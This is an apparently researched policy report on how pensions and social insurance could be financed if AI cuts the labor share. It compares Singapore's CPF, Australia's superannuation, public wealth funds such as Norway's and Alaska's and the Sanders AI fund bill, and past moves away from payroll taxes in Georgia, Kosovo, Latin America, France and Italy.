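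The returns are also uncertain. Over the five years to December 2025, 65 percent of members who invested Ordinary Account savings beat the 2.5 percent rate, as Chor reports, but 16 percent lost money. Members who invest in the new funds may do better than this, because the funds should be cheaper and better diversified than many of the more than 700 products now on offer.

In May, Parliament unanimously passed a motion that Singapore's AI transition should involve no jobless growth. Ng Chee Meng, who leads the National Trades Union Congress, proposed the motion. In his speech, *Motion on ‘An Artificial Intelligence Transition with No Jobless Growth’* (Ng, 2026), he asked the government to raise the income limit for Jobseeker Support and to require earlier notice of layoffs. The manpower minister had already said in March that he was reviewing the limit but wanted more experience with the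 scheme first (*Speech By Minister for Manpower Dr Tan See Leng*, Tan, 2026).

The motion created no new entitlement. Gov.sg's *How Singaporean Workers Are Supported Through the AI Transition* (2026) defines its aim as raising productivity without raising unemployment, along with retraining and good jobs. A country could achieve all of this while the labor share fell. In the growth case, everyone could keep a job at the same pay, and CPF contributions would stay at 12 while output doubled. Members would save as much as before but fall far behind owners of capital.

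In a commentary republished by Singapore Management University, the economist Li Jia welcomes the government's promise to protect every worker but worries about young people who can't find a first job. He suggests a temporary hiring credit for firms that take on graduates. The CPF makes this problem more serious because early contributions earn interest for longer. In the example above, contributions from ages 25 to 35 are about a quarter of all Special Account contributions by 55, but with interest they make up 40 percent of the balance. Someone who first found work at 35 would have about S$144,000 at 55, little more than the person who stopped at 40.

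*Singapore's AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers* (Khanna, 2026) argues for wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. An American program for workers displaced by trade paid half the difference for up to two years. Khanna cites research showing that the program raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points in the two years after a job loss and paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

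In his example, a financial analyst earns S$7,000 a month. If the analyst's next job paid 33 percent less, the average loss he cites for displaced workers, wage insurance on the American terms would pay S$1,155 a month. CPF contributions would still fall by about S$855 a month, unless contributions were also due on the insurance payments. Wage insurance seems a good answer to disruption in which most people find another job within a year or two. It would do nothing for those who found none, and the American evidence comes from an economy where other work was available.

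Professionals' unemployment rate held steady at 2.7 percent in 2026, while the rate for other workers rose from 2.8 to 3.5 percent. Salim reports that layoffs were most common among residents in their fifties, who were also less likely than average to be back at work within six months. The government attributes the rise in unemployment to older workers' difficulty in finding jobs and to weaker hiring in some industries, and doesn't mention AI. Losing a job in one's early fifties is bad timing for CPF savings, because workers aged 50 to 55 put a larger share of their wages into the Special Account than younger workers do.

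### Australia's accounts and its state pension

Australia also makes workers save for retirement in individual accounts, through a system called superannuation. Employers pay 12 percent of wages into private funds, which invest mostly in shares, bonds and property. Members receive the full return after fees and tax, and bear the losses. If AI raised profits, people who had already built up savings could gain much more than CPF members would.

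Unlike Singapore, Australia also has a tax-financed Age Pension. It starts at 67, generally requires ten years of residence, and doesn't depend on past work. A single person with little other income or wealth gets just over A$30,000 a year. The government reduces the pension for people who have more of either. Each A$1,000 of savings above a threshold lowers it by A$78 a year, though the family home doesn't count.

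The means test acts as insurance against low lifetime earnings. Within the range where the test applies, a retiree with A$100,000 less in savings would receive A$7,800 a year more, up to the full pension. Someone who lost work at 40 could also claim a means-tested unemployment payment with no fixed time limit. Coverage is therefore much better than in Singapore, but the government bears part of the loss, as Denmark's does when occupational pensions shrink. The means test also saves the government money when retirees' investments do well.

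Australia could find it difficult to pay for this, because its federal government gets about half of its revenue from personal income tax, most of it on wages. A collapse in the labor share would reduce that revenue just as more people qualified for a full pension. Singapore could fund a similar pension more easily, but Singaporeans without savings would have no right to one unless Parliament created it.

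## Could income from publicly owned capital replace payroll contributions?

Retirement accounts in Singapore and Australia give workers some capital, but only in proportion to their wages. A public wealth fund could own capital on everyone's behalf and pay returns even to people who have never worked. Its income would rise as capital's share of the economy rose. The main difficulty is acquiring enough capital.

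Suppose a fund in the worked economy owns 30 percent of all capital and therefore receives 30 percent of all income other than wages.

| | Start | Growth case | Shrinking-payroll case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All income other than wages | 40 | 140 | 87.5 |
| Fund's income from a 30% stake | 12 | 42 | 26.25 |
| Revenue from a 20% charge on wages | 12 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Pensions, if they follow output | 12 | 24 | 15 |

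As a share of the economy, the fund's income depends only on its stake and the labor share:

fund income ÷ output = stake × (1 − labor share).

When the labor share falls from 60 to 30 percent, the fund's income rises from 12 to 21 percent of output in both cases. The government could let pensions grow with the economy and have money left over.

This assumes that new investment doesn't dilute the fund's stake. If the capital stock doubled and private investors paid for all the new capital, the stake would fall from 30 percent to 15 percent. The fund would earn 21 in the growth case and about 13 in the shrinking-payroll case. To keep its 30 percent, it would have to pay for 30 percent of net new investment out of income it could otherwise spend.

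The economy in the worked example also makes the task look easier than it is, because it counts depreciation and taxes as income that a fund could collect. After-tax corporate profits, interest and rents make up nearly 17 percent of American income in DiSalvo and York's breakdown. A fund that paid out 12 percent of total income would need to collect about 70 percent of those returns, or own a large amount of capital in other countries.

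### How large the fund would have to be

A fund needs assets equal to the yearly revenue it has to replace divided by the share of its value it can spend each year. A fund that can spend 4 percent of its value each year needs assets worth 300 percent of GDP to replace revenue worth 12 percent of GDP.

| Revenue to replace | Share of GDP | Assets needed at a 4% draw | Assets needed at a 3% draw |
|---|---|---|---|
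| Pension contributions in the worked economy | 12% | 300% of GDP | 400% of GDP |
| American social contributions, 2023 | 6.0% | 150% of GDP | 200% of GDP |
| German social contributions, 2023 | 14.3% | 358% of GDP | 477% of GDP |

Social Security's payroll taxes alone raised about $1.3 trillion in 2025. Replacing them would take a fund of about $33 trillion if the government withdrew 4 percent of it each year.

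Saving that much from ordinary taxes would take generations. Suppose a government sets aside 2 percent of GDP a year, earns 4 percent after inflation, reinvests everything, and the economy grows by 2 percent a year. The fund reaches 300 percent of GDP after about 70 years. Setting aside 5 percent of GDP would shorten this to 40 years, but taxpayers would also have to pay for current pensions during that time.

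Even then, a fund that spent its whole 4 percent return would keep its purchasing power but shrink relative to a growing economy. To stay a constant share of GDP, it could spend only about 2 percent of its assets a year, so it would need assets of 600 percent of GDP.

A much smaller fund could still work as insurance. Payroll contributions would continue, and the fund would cover what they no longer brought in. In the shrinking-payroll case, the pension system is short by 4.5, about 5 percent of all non-wage income. If capital earns 4 percent, a 5 percent stake costs about half a year's output at the start. A government saving 2 percent of GDP a year could build that stake in about 20 years.

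### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

Norway comes closest to having a fund of the size in the table. Its Government Pension Fund Global was worth 22,014 billion kroner, more than $2 trillion, at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is almost five times the country's mainland GDP, which excludes offshore oil and gas.

The fund's spending rule requires withdrawals to match its expected real return on average over time. The government puts that return at 3 percent, according to Energy Market Price (2025). Withdrawals have been a little lower. *The Revised National Budget* puts them at 579 billion kroner for 2026, or 2.7 percent of the fund and 12.6 percent of mainland GDP. For 2027, the government proposed 608.4 billion, also 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner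 neste år* (2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion, according to the same outlet's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026).

Norway therefore already receives about as much from its fund, relative to its mainland economy, as pensions cost in the economy in the worked example. But the money goes into the general budget, and in the original 2026 proposal, *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the government expected it to pay for only 26.8 percent of spending. Taxes, many of them on wages, still have to pay for most of the rest.

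Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from part of the income of its Permanent Fund. The fund's latest annual report values it at $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The fund's yearly transfer of $3.8 billion supplied roughly two thirds of the state revenue that isn't reserved for particular purposes. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025), and more than 600,000 people qualified. For 2026, the Permanent Fund Dividend Division lists a payment of $1,200, of which $200 is energy relief. Sabbatini, of the *Juneau Independent*, attributes the extra $200 to unexpectedly high oil prices during the Iran war and reports that the 2025 dividend was the lowest after inflation since payments began in 1982.

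In practice, the legislature decides the amount. In 2024 it reserved a quarter of the fund's transfer for dividends and the rest for public services (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024). Lawmakers usually set a total for the state to divide among recipients, but in 2025 they fixed the amount per person at $1,000 (Juneau Empire, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). A quarter of that year's $3.8 billion transfer would have paid each recipient roughly $1,500.

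Alaska's dividend does well on coverage, since it doesn't depend on a work record, but poorly on adequacy. The fund holds about $150,000 for each recipient, a large amount by any country's standards. Even if the state had paid out the whole transfer instead of spending some on services, each person would have received only about $6,000 for the year.

Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil revenue. Most governments would face the problem of finding the money without first taxing wages or borrowing. Singapore built up its large reserves without oil, but this took decades.

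### Buying shares after prices have risen

A country that starts late faces another problem, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect. Suppose investors require a return of 4 percent. Capital that earns 40 a year is then worth 1,000, and a fund can buy 30 percent of it for 300. If investors learn that the growth case is coming and capital will soon earn 140, its price jumps to 3,500. (This leaves out new investment and the delay before profits rise.)

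| | Fund buys before the news | Fund buys after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Price of all capital | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Stake that 300 can buy | 30% | 8.6% |
| Fund's income once capital earns 140 | 42 | 12 |

The late buyer gets an ordinary 4 percent return. Profits have risen three and a half times, but the people who owned the shares before the news keep the gain. If the government borrowed the 300 at 4 percent, it would gain nothing.

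A government that buys shares late can still benefit if profits turn out higher than investors expected. Shares would be useful insurance for a government that thought a collapse in the labor share more likely than markets did. But it would lose money if AI companies fell short of expectations, and those expectations already seem high. The Sanders proposal below values half of the largest American AI companies at $7 trillion.

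A government avoids this problem if companies donate shares or hand them over as a tax. It doesn't pay the market price, so it receives its part of the expected profits no matter when it acts, and existing shareholders bear the cost.

### Proposals for a public stake in AI companies

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a 2026 policy paper. The fund would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, according to a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The company's page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them and related ones.

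Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more detailed plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. It would make large AI companies pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government owned half of each company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury. No cash would leave the company, but existing shareholders would own half as much of it.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centers, computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Companies that also had other businesses would first have to separate the AI part. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing.

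Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. The payments would total $350 billion a year, about a quarter of what Social Security's payroll taxes raise. By this estimate, the income from owning half of the American AI industry could not replace payroll contributions at current valuations, though it could cover a large part of a shortfall.

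The fund may not have the cash. The bill bars payouts that would require selling shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion a year as half owner, companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion a year, or 5 percent of the companies' market value. Fast-growing companies usually pay out far less because they reinvest their profits.

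To prevent dilution of the public stake, the bill would require a company that issued more shares, including to employees, to give the government an equal number. This would keep the public stake at half, but it would make raising money expensive. Suppose a company sells $100 million of new shares to fund a project. The government would receive another $100 million of shares for free, so the project would have to add more than $200 million to the company's value before existing private shareholders gained anything. If the public stake were 10 percent, that threshold would be about $111 million.

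Companies could avoid this cost by using loans or retained profits, but young companies often have little of either. The tax would also apply to companies that passed the $200 million threshold later, so founders and investors would know in advance that they would lose half their shares if the company succeeded. This lends some support to critics quoted by The Center Square, who argue that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad.

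The bill's findings stretch the evidence by presenting OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. The Musk remark they quote is about federal checks and doesn't mention a fund, and a company can favor a public stake without wanting to give up half its shares.

Most other countries could not copy the plan, because they have no comparable AI companies to tax. Germany could collect shares from German firms that use AI, but it would probably have to buy shares in American developers at market prices.

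### Helping households own capital

Governments could also help people build up their own capital. Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025) propose policies to raise household savings, especially among people who own little, in the Harvard working paper *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*. They offer this as a complement to benefits and retraining, partly because they see limits to the alternatives. Higher taxes on capital could push profits abroad, particularly from small countries. A basic income of $1,000 a month for the whole workforce would strain most budgets, especially those of poorer OECD members.

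They expect the policy to help most in countries with low household savings, weak benefits or aging populations, and to be valuable for self-employed people who can't claim the usual support. Where households already save a lot, they suggest letting people withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early, but only after the government declares a prolonged unemployment crisis.

Such a rule would have given the Singaporean worker who lost work at 40 about S$25,000 from the Special Account, or five months' pay. That would help during a job search, but it would also reduce an already small pension. A permanent income of $1,000 a month would require $300,000 at a 4 percent draw.

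The proposal fits the moderate scenario that Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues have in mind, in which unemployment rises for a time and many displaced workers then find new jobs. It would work less well if the labor share collapsed, because people without wages can't save. Their budget simulation also assumes that tax revenue grows in proportion to GDP, which would overestimate revenue if income shifted from labor to more lightly taxed capital. The government could instead deposit money or shares in everyone's account, but it would then need to obtain the same assets that a public fund would need.

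### Market risk and concentration

Income from capital is less steady than income from a payroll charge. Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the Norwegian fund, reports in *The investments* that shares made up 72.1 percent of the fund's value in mid-2026. The fund returned 15.1 percent in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*. But in the third quarter of 2026 its value fell by 670 billion kroner, more than a full year's withdrawals. Of this, 278 billion came from investment losses on bonds, which lost 3.5 percent as interest rates rose, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026).

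The Norwegian government (2026) warns that budgets must allow for a sudden, large fall in the fund's value. If the fund permanently lost 30 percent of its value and the government kept withdrawing the same percentage, Norway would have to replace about 8 percent of its state budget.

A government can spread such a loss over several years. Norway's rule allows this by requiring withdrawals to match the expected return only on average. The Sanders bill would smooth payouts much less because it bases each year's payout on the fund's average value over that year. If AI shares halved and did not recover, the payment would fall from about $1,000 to about $500 within two years. Sanders's office argues that companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would still lose income.

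A better defense is that the fund would earn more when payrolls shrank. Dynan and colleagues think policies that work across different AI scenarios would be especially valuable, and combining a fund with payroll contributions is one such policy. If AI fell short of expectations, the fund would earn less, but payroll contributions would still bring in revenue. The protection is much weaker in an ordinary recession, when share prices and employment often fall together.

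How well a fund offsets lost payroll revenue also depends on which companies it owns. Norway's fund invests in many industries around the world, while the Sanders fund would own only AI companies. These would be the companies most likely to gain from AI replacing workers if they could charge high prices. But in the RAND scenarios where companies sell AI at cost, AI developers would earn little even as wages fell. Some of the gains might go instead to owners of land, energy or other things that remained scarce, and a fund with broad holdings would receive at least part of that income.

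### Who votes the shares

A government that owned half of an industry could use its votes for purposes other than revenue, and under the Sanders bill it would. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint company directors. They would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicted with the company's financial interests. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. Doing so might be wise but would probably lower the value of the fund, and the same commission would be responsible for both restraining these companies and earning money from them.

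The bill includes some protections against misuse. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove a commissioner only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Commissioners could not hold AI shares or coordinate the conduct of competing companies, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. These rules address corruption and partisanship better than the conflict between safety and revenue.

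A fund meant mainly to pay for pensions could avoid much of that conflict by holding small stakes in many companies, or non-voting shares, and leaving safety to regulators. Norway's fund managers compare their returns with a benchmark index, which they trailed by 0.28 percentage points in 2025. Public comparisons like this make it easier to notice when political decisions are costing the fund money.

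## What happened when countries took social insurance off payrolls?

A government can't build a large wealth fund quickly, so if wages fell suddenly, it would probably have to replace lost contributions with other taxes. Several countries have done this for part of their social insurance. Georgia and Kosovo had little choice, because their contributory systems had stopped working. In much of Latin America, contributory systems had never covered most workers. France and Italy had working systems but chose to fund them differently.

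### Georgia's flat pension

Georgia became independent from the Soviet Union in 1991. Its output fell by roughly 70 percent within a few years, hyperinflation wiped out savings, and much of the remaining work moved off the books. In 1995 the government introduced a flat-rate pension, according to IOPS, the international organization of pension supervisors. A social insurance fund paid for it from employers' and employees' contributions until 2004, when the government began paying for it from the general budget.

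In 2003, Georgia passed one law on mandatory social security and another on individual accounts, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Programs Throughout the World* (2008). But a new government came to power after mass protests that November, and in 2005 parliament replaced the contributory system with a universal pension paid from taxes, according to the consultancy ACT. *Political economy of old age pension reforms in Georgia* attributes the 2004–2008 reforms to political factors and liberal economic ideology, so economic collapse was not the only cause.

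The government stopped tying pensions to contributions but at first kept a 20 percent social tax on wages. In 2008 it merged this tax with income tax at a single rate of 25 percent, which it cut to 20 percent a year later. Workers therefore still helped pay for pensions through income tax.

This arrangement provides very broad coverage. Men receive the pension from 65 and women from 60, whether or not they have worked. But the pension is small, at 15.9 percent of the average wage in 2023, according to the ISET Policy Institute (2024), a research center in Tbilisi. The charity HelpAge puts the standard amount at 350 lari a month, or 16.7 percent of GDP per head.

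Even a pension this small is expensive in an aging country. In *Voluntary Private Pension Reform in Georgia*, Nutsubidze and Nutsubidze (2024) put the cost at about 5 percent of GDP and report projections that it will exceed 7 percent by 2075. They consider this unsustainable because pensions would then take up about a third of the state budget.

After a review in 2014 and 2015, the cabinet decided to link future increases to inflation and add a contributory scheme, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Supplementary Note on Pension Reform*. Compulsory savings accounts followed in 2019. The worker, the employer and the government each pay in 2 percent of the worker's wage. By 2024 the scheme had 1.5 million members, about 90 percent of employees.

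Fifteen years after Georgia took its pensions off payrolls, it turned back to payrolls to make them adequate. Nutsubidze and Nutsubidze expect the flat pension and the payroll-funded pension together to replace about 37 percent of an average earner's wage after 35 years of formal employment. The flat pension would provide less than half of that, and someone without formal work would get only the flat pension.

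### Kosovo's fresh start

Kosovo replaced its system much faster. After the war of 1998–99, the United Nations administered the territory, and foreign consultants designed a new pension system. In *The Kosovar basic old age pension as universalist exception amidst clientelist fragmentation*, Guardiancich (2018) writes that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) feared that debate among local politicians would delay the reform. The legislation passed before a Kosovar government was in place.

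The old Yugoslav pension system would have been hard to revive. It had covered only about half of Kosovo's elderly. The Serbian authorities had dismissed 145,000 people from public services and state enterprises and stopped paying benefits to ethnic Albanians, and a NATO missile had destroyed some of the contribution records. Abels adds in *Universal old-age pensions in Kosovo*, a World Bank brief, that the designers wanted to avoid high contribution rates and had no fair way to treat people who couldn't contribute because they had lost their jobs.

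From 2002, everyone aged 65 or over could claim a flat pension paid from the budget. It began at €28 a month and had reached €75 by 2017. Abels calculates that €75 was about 23 percent of GDP per head, and that the program cost 2.1 percent of GDP in 2015.

| | Georgia | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| General budget pays since | 2004 | 2002 |
| Flat pension, share of average wage, 2023 | 15.9% | About 18% |
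| Cost, share of GDP | About 5% | Just under 2% |
| Compulsory saving, share of wages | 6%, including 2% from the government | 10% |
| Saving began | 2019 | 2002 |

Kosovo's pension is slightly larger relative to wages but costs less than half as much relative to GDP, mainly because Kosovo has one of the youngest populations in Europe. In the IMF paper *The Challenge of Pension Reform in Kosovo*, Bonthuis and Thaçi (2025) project that the ratio of old people to working-age people will nearly triple within three decades.

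They also criticize how the government sets the amount. The law allows for increases in line with the cost of living, but governments have raised the pension irregularly and without a clear reason. The latest increases were 20 percent in October 2024 and 25 percent in November 2025, according to the IMF's *Republic of Kosovo 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Together they raised the pension by half, to €150 a month. Wages in formal jobs rose less, by about 31 percent over 2024 and 2025.

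Kosova.Today's *Pensionet bazike të moshës dominojnë në Kosovë* (2026) reports that about 174,000 people drew Kosovo's basic pension in October 2026. At €150 a month each, these pensions cost about €313 million a year, about 2.6 percent of GDP. Bonthuis and Thaçi had expected spending to reach only 2.5 percent of GDP by 2040 if pensions rose in line with prices.

The savings accounts have added little for most people. Workers and employers each contribute at least 5 percent of pay, but only 29.9 percent of working-age people had a job in 2019. The World Bank's *Western Balkans Social Protection Situational Analyses* (2022) finds that about a third of the working-age population participates, and that payments stop when an account is empty. Members withdrew about a tenth of all savings during the pandemic.

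General taxes suit an economy like Kosovo's better than payroll charges. Kosovo raises most of its tax revenue from value-added tax (VAT), excise and customs duties. Relatives abroad sent home money worth 12.4 percent of GDP in 2025. Payroll charges would not apply to this money, but families pay tax when they spend it.

Dropping contributions left open what the state owed to people who had already paid them. From 2007 the government paid a higher pension, also from the budget, to people with at least 15 years of contributions to the Yugoslav system. In 2023 this pension averaged €212 a month, twice the basic pension, and about 48,000 people received it.

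Governments then added pensions for war veterans, teachers and other groups, and the basic pension now receives less than 40 percent of public pension spending. In 2016 the labor ministry proposed means-testing it, which would have freed money for the veterans, but the plan stalled. Guardiancich argues that the basic pension was an easy target because it pays everyone the same, which makes it an expensive way for politicians to reward particular supporters.

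### Latin America's pensions without contributions

Many Latin American countries built contributory pensions for public employees and workers in large firms, but left out farmworkers, street vendors, domestic workers and others without a formal contract. From the late 1980s, governments increasingly added tax-financed pensions while keeping the contributory systems.

Brazil was an early case. Its 1988 constitution gave rural workers the same minimum pension as urban ones, and laws passed in 1991 put this into effect. Men could claim from 60 and women from 55 by showing that they had worked on the land, even if they had never contributed. The pension equals the minimum wage and is far more generous than Georgia's or Kosovo's. A small levy on sales of farm produce covers part of the cost, and urban contributions and general taxes cover most of the rest.

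When Bolivia partly privatized its state companies in the 1990s, it kept shares in them for its citizens. Starting in 1997, it used the returns to pay people over 65 a yearly sum. In 2008 it replaced that payment with a monthly pension from age 60, funded mainly by a tax on oil and gas. People who also have a contributory pension receive a smaller amount.

Chile had moved most workers into individual accounts in 1981. By the 2000s it was clear that many would retire with very little because they had spent long periods in informal work or out of the labor force. A 2008 reform introduced a tax-financed pension for the poorest 60 percent of the population, and a 2022 reform extended tax-financed support to about 90 percent of people aged 65 and over. Chile is the most relevant precedent for Singapore because it kept its individual accounts and used taxes to supplement them.

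Mexico went further in 2019 with a pension that requires neither contributions nor a means test. The eligibility age was initially 68 for most people and is now 65.

These programs brought pensions to millions of people who would otherwise have had none, and several expanded while economies were growing and revenue from oil, gas or metals was high. Unlike a single universal system, they also give low-paid workers and their employers a reason to keep jobs off the books, because contributions look more like a tax to workers who expect to get the free pension anyway. A means test strengthens that incentive, because saving for a larger pension can reduce the free one.

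### France's levy on nearly all income

The French government created the *contribution sociale généralisée* (CSG), or general social contribution, to rely less on payroll contributions. Prime Minister Michel Rocard wanted financing that was more secure and more widely shared, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Parliament narrowly approved the levy in November 1990, when a motion of censure brought by the right and backed by the Communists failed.

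The CSG took effect in February 1991 at 1.1 percent. It applies to wages, pensions, unemployment benefits, rents, dividends and interest. The money goes to social security, but the Constitutional Council ruled that the levy is a tax, so paying it doesn't earn a person benefits. Governments raised the rate on wages to 2.4 percent in 1993 and 3.4 percent in 1997. In 1998 they made the largest increase, to 7.5 percent, and cut the employee's health insurance contribution from 5.5 to 0.75 percent of pay.

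In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron's government raised most CSG rates by another 1.7 points. In return it abolished the rest of employees' health contribution and, by October, their 2.4 percent unemployment contribution. An employee earning €2,000 a month before deductions saved €63 a month in contributions and paid about €33 more in CSG, a gain of €30.

Pensioners paid no such contributions, so they gained nothing when these were cut. The higher CSG rate of 8.3 percent cost someone with a monthly pension of €2,000 an extra €34 a month. After the yellow vest protests in late 2018, the government created a middle rate of 6.6 percent from January 2019, which returned many pensioners to their old rate. Those on the lowest incomes pay no CSG. About 11 million retirees, or 71 percent of those in the main state scheme, pay it, according to L'Assurance retraite's *Les prélèvements obligatoires sur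 les retraites* (2025).

The CSG was due to bring in €127.6 billion in 2020, compared with €79 billion from the ordinary income tax, according to the trade union federation FNTE-CGT (2020). This CSG revenue was about 29 percent higher than in 2017, mostly because of the rate increase. Still, contributions brought in more than three times as much as the CSG in 2023.

The CSG also depends more on wages than its broad base suggests. CGT Finances' *Mémo sécu n°23*, another union publication, attributes 67 percent of the levy's 2024 revenue to income from work, 20 percent to pensions and other benefits, and 13 percent to capital. The levy applies to income that households receive, so retained profits are not subject to it until shareholders collect dividends or sell their shares.

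The table applies this mix to the worked cases, with a rate that raises 12 at the start. It assumes that benefits stay constant and that the capital income subject to the levy grows as fast as all non-wage income.

| Revenue from | Start | Growth case | Shrinking-payroll case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% charge on wages | 12 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Levy with the CSG's mix | 12 | 15.9 | 10.8 |
| 12% tax on all income | 12 | 24 | 15 |

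In the shrinking-payroll case, the levy recovers almost three quarters of the 4.5 that a payroll charge would lose, but this depends on the capital assumption. If the additional profits stayed inside companies or went to foreign owners, the levy would raise only about 9. The levy also taxes the benefits it pays for, so pensioners bear some of the cost.

### Italy's tax on value added, and why it shrank

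On January 1, 1998, Italy moved its employer health contributions onto a different tax base by introducing the *imposta regionale sulle attività produttive* (IRAP), a regional tax on productive activities. IRAP replaced several levies, including contributions to the national health service, a local income tax and a municipal business tax (Mondaq, 1998). Residents had been entitled to public health care since 1978, so the change affected who paid for care without changing who qualified for it.

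A company's IRAP base was roughly its sales minus depreciation and the goods and services it bought from other firms. This left the income the firm generated, whether it went to workers as wages, to lenders as interest or to owners as profit. The standard rate was 4.25 percent until 2007 and 3.9 percent from 2008, according to a tax adviser's *Table of Corporate Income Tax and IRAP Rates* on Taxing.it. Banks and insurers pay more, and regions can adjust the rate by up to 0.92 percentage points.

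In principle this is close to the ideal base for a country worried about its labor share. If a firm replaced workers with its own software and kept the savings as profit, its tax would not change. (If it rented the software from a foreign supplier, the rental fee would count as a purchase and drop out of the base.)

The tax helped firms that employed many people, because they no longer paid health contributions. Firms with large debts tended to lose, since they couldn't deduct interest. So did firms with losses, which could still owe the tax. For example, a company with a wage bill of €700,000 and a loss of €100,000 had a taxable base of €600,000 and owed €25,500. IRAP was also not deductible from income tax, unlike most of the taxes it replaced.

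Employers came to see IRAP as a tax on jobs, even though the contributions it replaced had taxed jobs more heavily. Once those contributions were gone, firms stopped comparing IRAP with them and saw that hiring someone increased their tax bill, even in a bad year. Some also challenged it in court. An Italian bank argued that IRAP broke the EU's ban on taxes that duplicate VAT, and the European Court of Justice did not reject the argument until 2006.

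Italian governments began reducing IRAP's charge on labor in 2007. By 2015 unemployment was around 12 percent, and the government removed the whole cost of permanent employees from the tax base to encourage firms to hire people on permanent contracts. Istat, the national statistics office, estimated in *The effects of tax provisions on enterprises* that this would cut the tax burden of about 40 percent of companies in 2016. IRAP revenue fell from more than 2 percent of GDP before the cuts to less than 1.5 percent after them. Since then governments have exempted more groups, including many self-employed people, according to Taxing.it's *IRAP in Italy*.

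Once wages are exempt, the tax falls mainly on profit and interest. In *From IRAP to CBIT*, Manzo and Monteduro (2010) had modeled a deduction of this kind and compared the result to a comprehensive business income tax. A tax that exempts wages raises much less today, but its revenue would grow faster if the labor share collapsed. In the worked economy, a 3.9 percent tax on all output raises 3.9 at the start and 4.9 in the shrinking-payroll case. With wages exempt, it raises 1.6 and 3.4, respectively.

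The exemption therefore does less harm in a future with few wages than it does now. It also gives firms less reason to automate than the original tax did, and much less than the contributions did. But it leaves the government with little revenue from the tax in the years before profits rise. Restoring the old tax base would also be politically difficult, because employers of permanent staff would face a new charge on their payrolls.

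### How far these cases carry over

Georgia and Kosovo show that a state can pay nearly every old person a pension without contribution records or a large formal workforce, but they are weaker evidence that it can pay a good pension. If pensioners were a fifth of the population in the worked economy and each received 16.7 percent of output per head, as in Georgia, pensions would cost 4.2 in the shrinking-payroll case and 6.7 in the growth case. Even the old 20 percent charge on wages would cover that, but pensioners had been promised 12. In Germany, a pension of this size would be a little over €700 a month.

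Poverty explains much of the difference. Georgia's government had to rebuild tax collection after most of the economy had disappeared, and Kosovo's started from almost nothing. In both worked cases, output rises, so a government with a competent tax authority would have more income to tax. The low benefits in Georgia and Kosovo are therefore a poor guide to benefits in a rich country hit by AI, provided it can tax the new profits.

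Old pension promises, however, would make the switch harder for a rich country. Georgia's crisis had already destroyed most of the value of such promises, and fewer than half of Kosovo's elderly had claims under the Yugoslav system. Even so, Kosovo eventually paid those who did twice the basic amount. In Germany or the United States, almost every retiree has a contribution record, and many have planned their lives around the pension it earned. A government that switched to a flat pension would have to pay them the difference for decades or break its promises.

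The French and Italian reforms are closer to what a rich country would do. Once parliament had agreed, both countries moved large amounts of revenue to a new base within a year, so speed need not be an obstacle. But both did so while payrolls were intact, which allowed the government to cut contributions in exchange for the new tax. French employees accepted a higher CSG because their contributions fell by more. If payrolls had already shrunk, the new tax would have to replace lost revenue, and the government could not offer a matching cut.

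Both countries also began with health care, which is easier to take off payrolls. It doesn't depend on past earnings, so a government can pay for it from any tax without changing what patients receive. Earnings-related pensions are harder to move because members see them as earned. France and Italy have used taxes to support their pension systems for decades, but neither has taken its main pension off payrolls.

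## Which tax bases could replace wages?

To replace lost payroll contributions, a government would need to tax something that had grown while wages fell. Most of that growth would have gone to owners of capital. The government could tax their income when they earn it, when they sell assets or when they spend the money. It could also tax AI itself.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, set out a theory for choosing among these options. They consider machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work and divide the effects into two stages. In the first, human labor loses most of its value, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. They recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes in the first stage and on capital taxes in the second.

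### Why consumption comes first

In their model, the most that a flat tax on wages can raise is

maximum revenue ÷ output = labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share),

where ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46 percent of output to 26 percent when the labor share falls from 60 to 30 percent. Reaching even the lower figure would take a tax rate of 87 percent.

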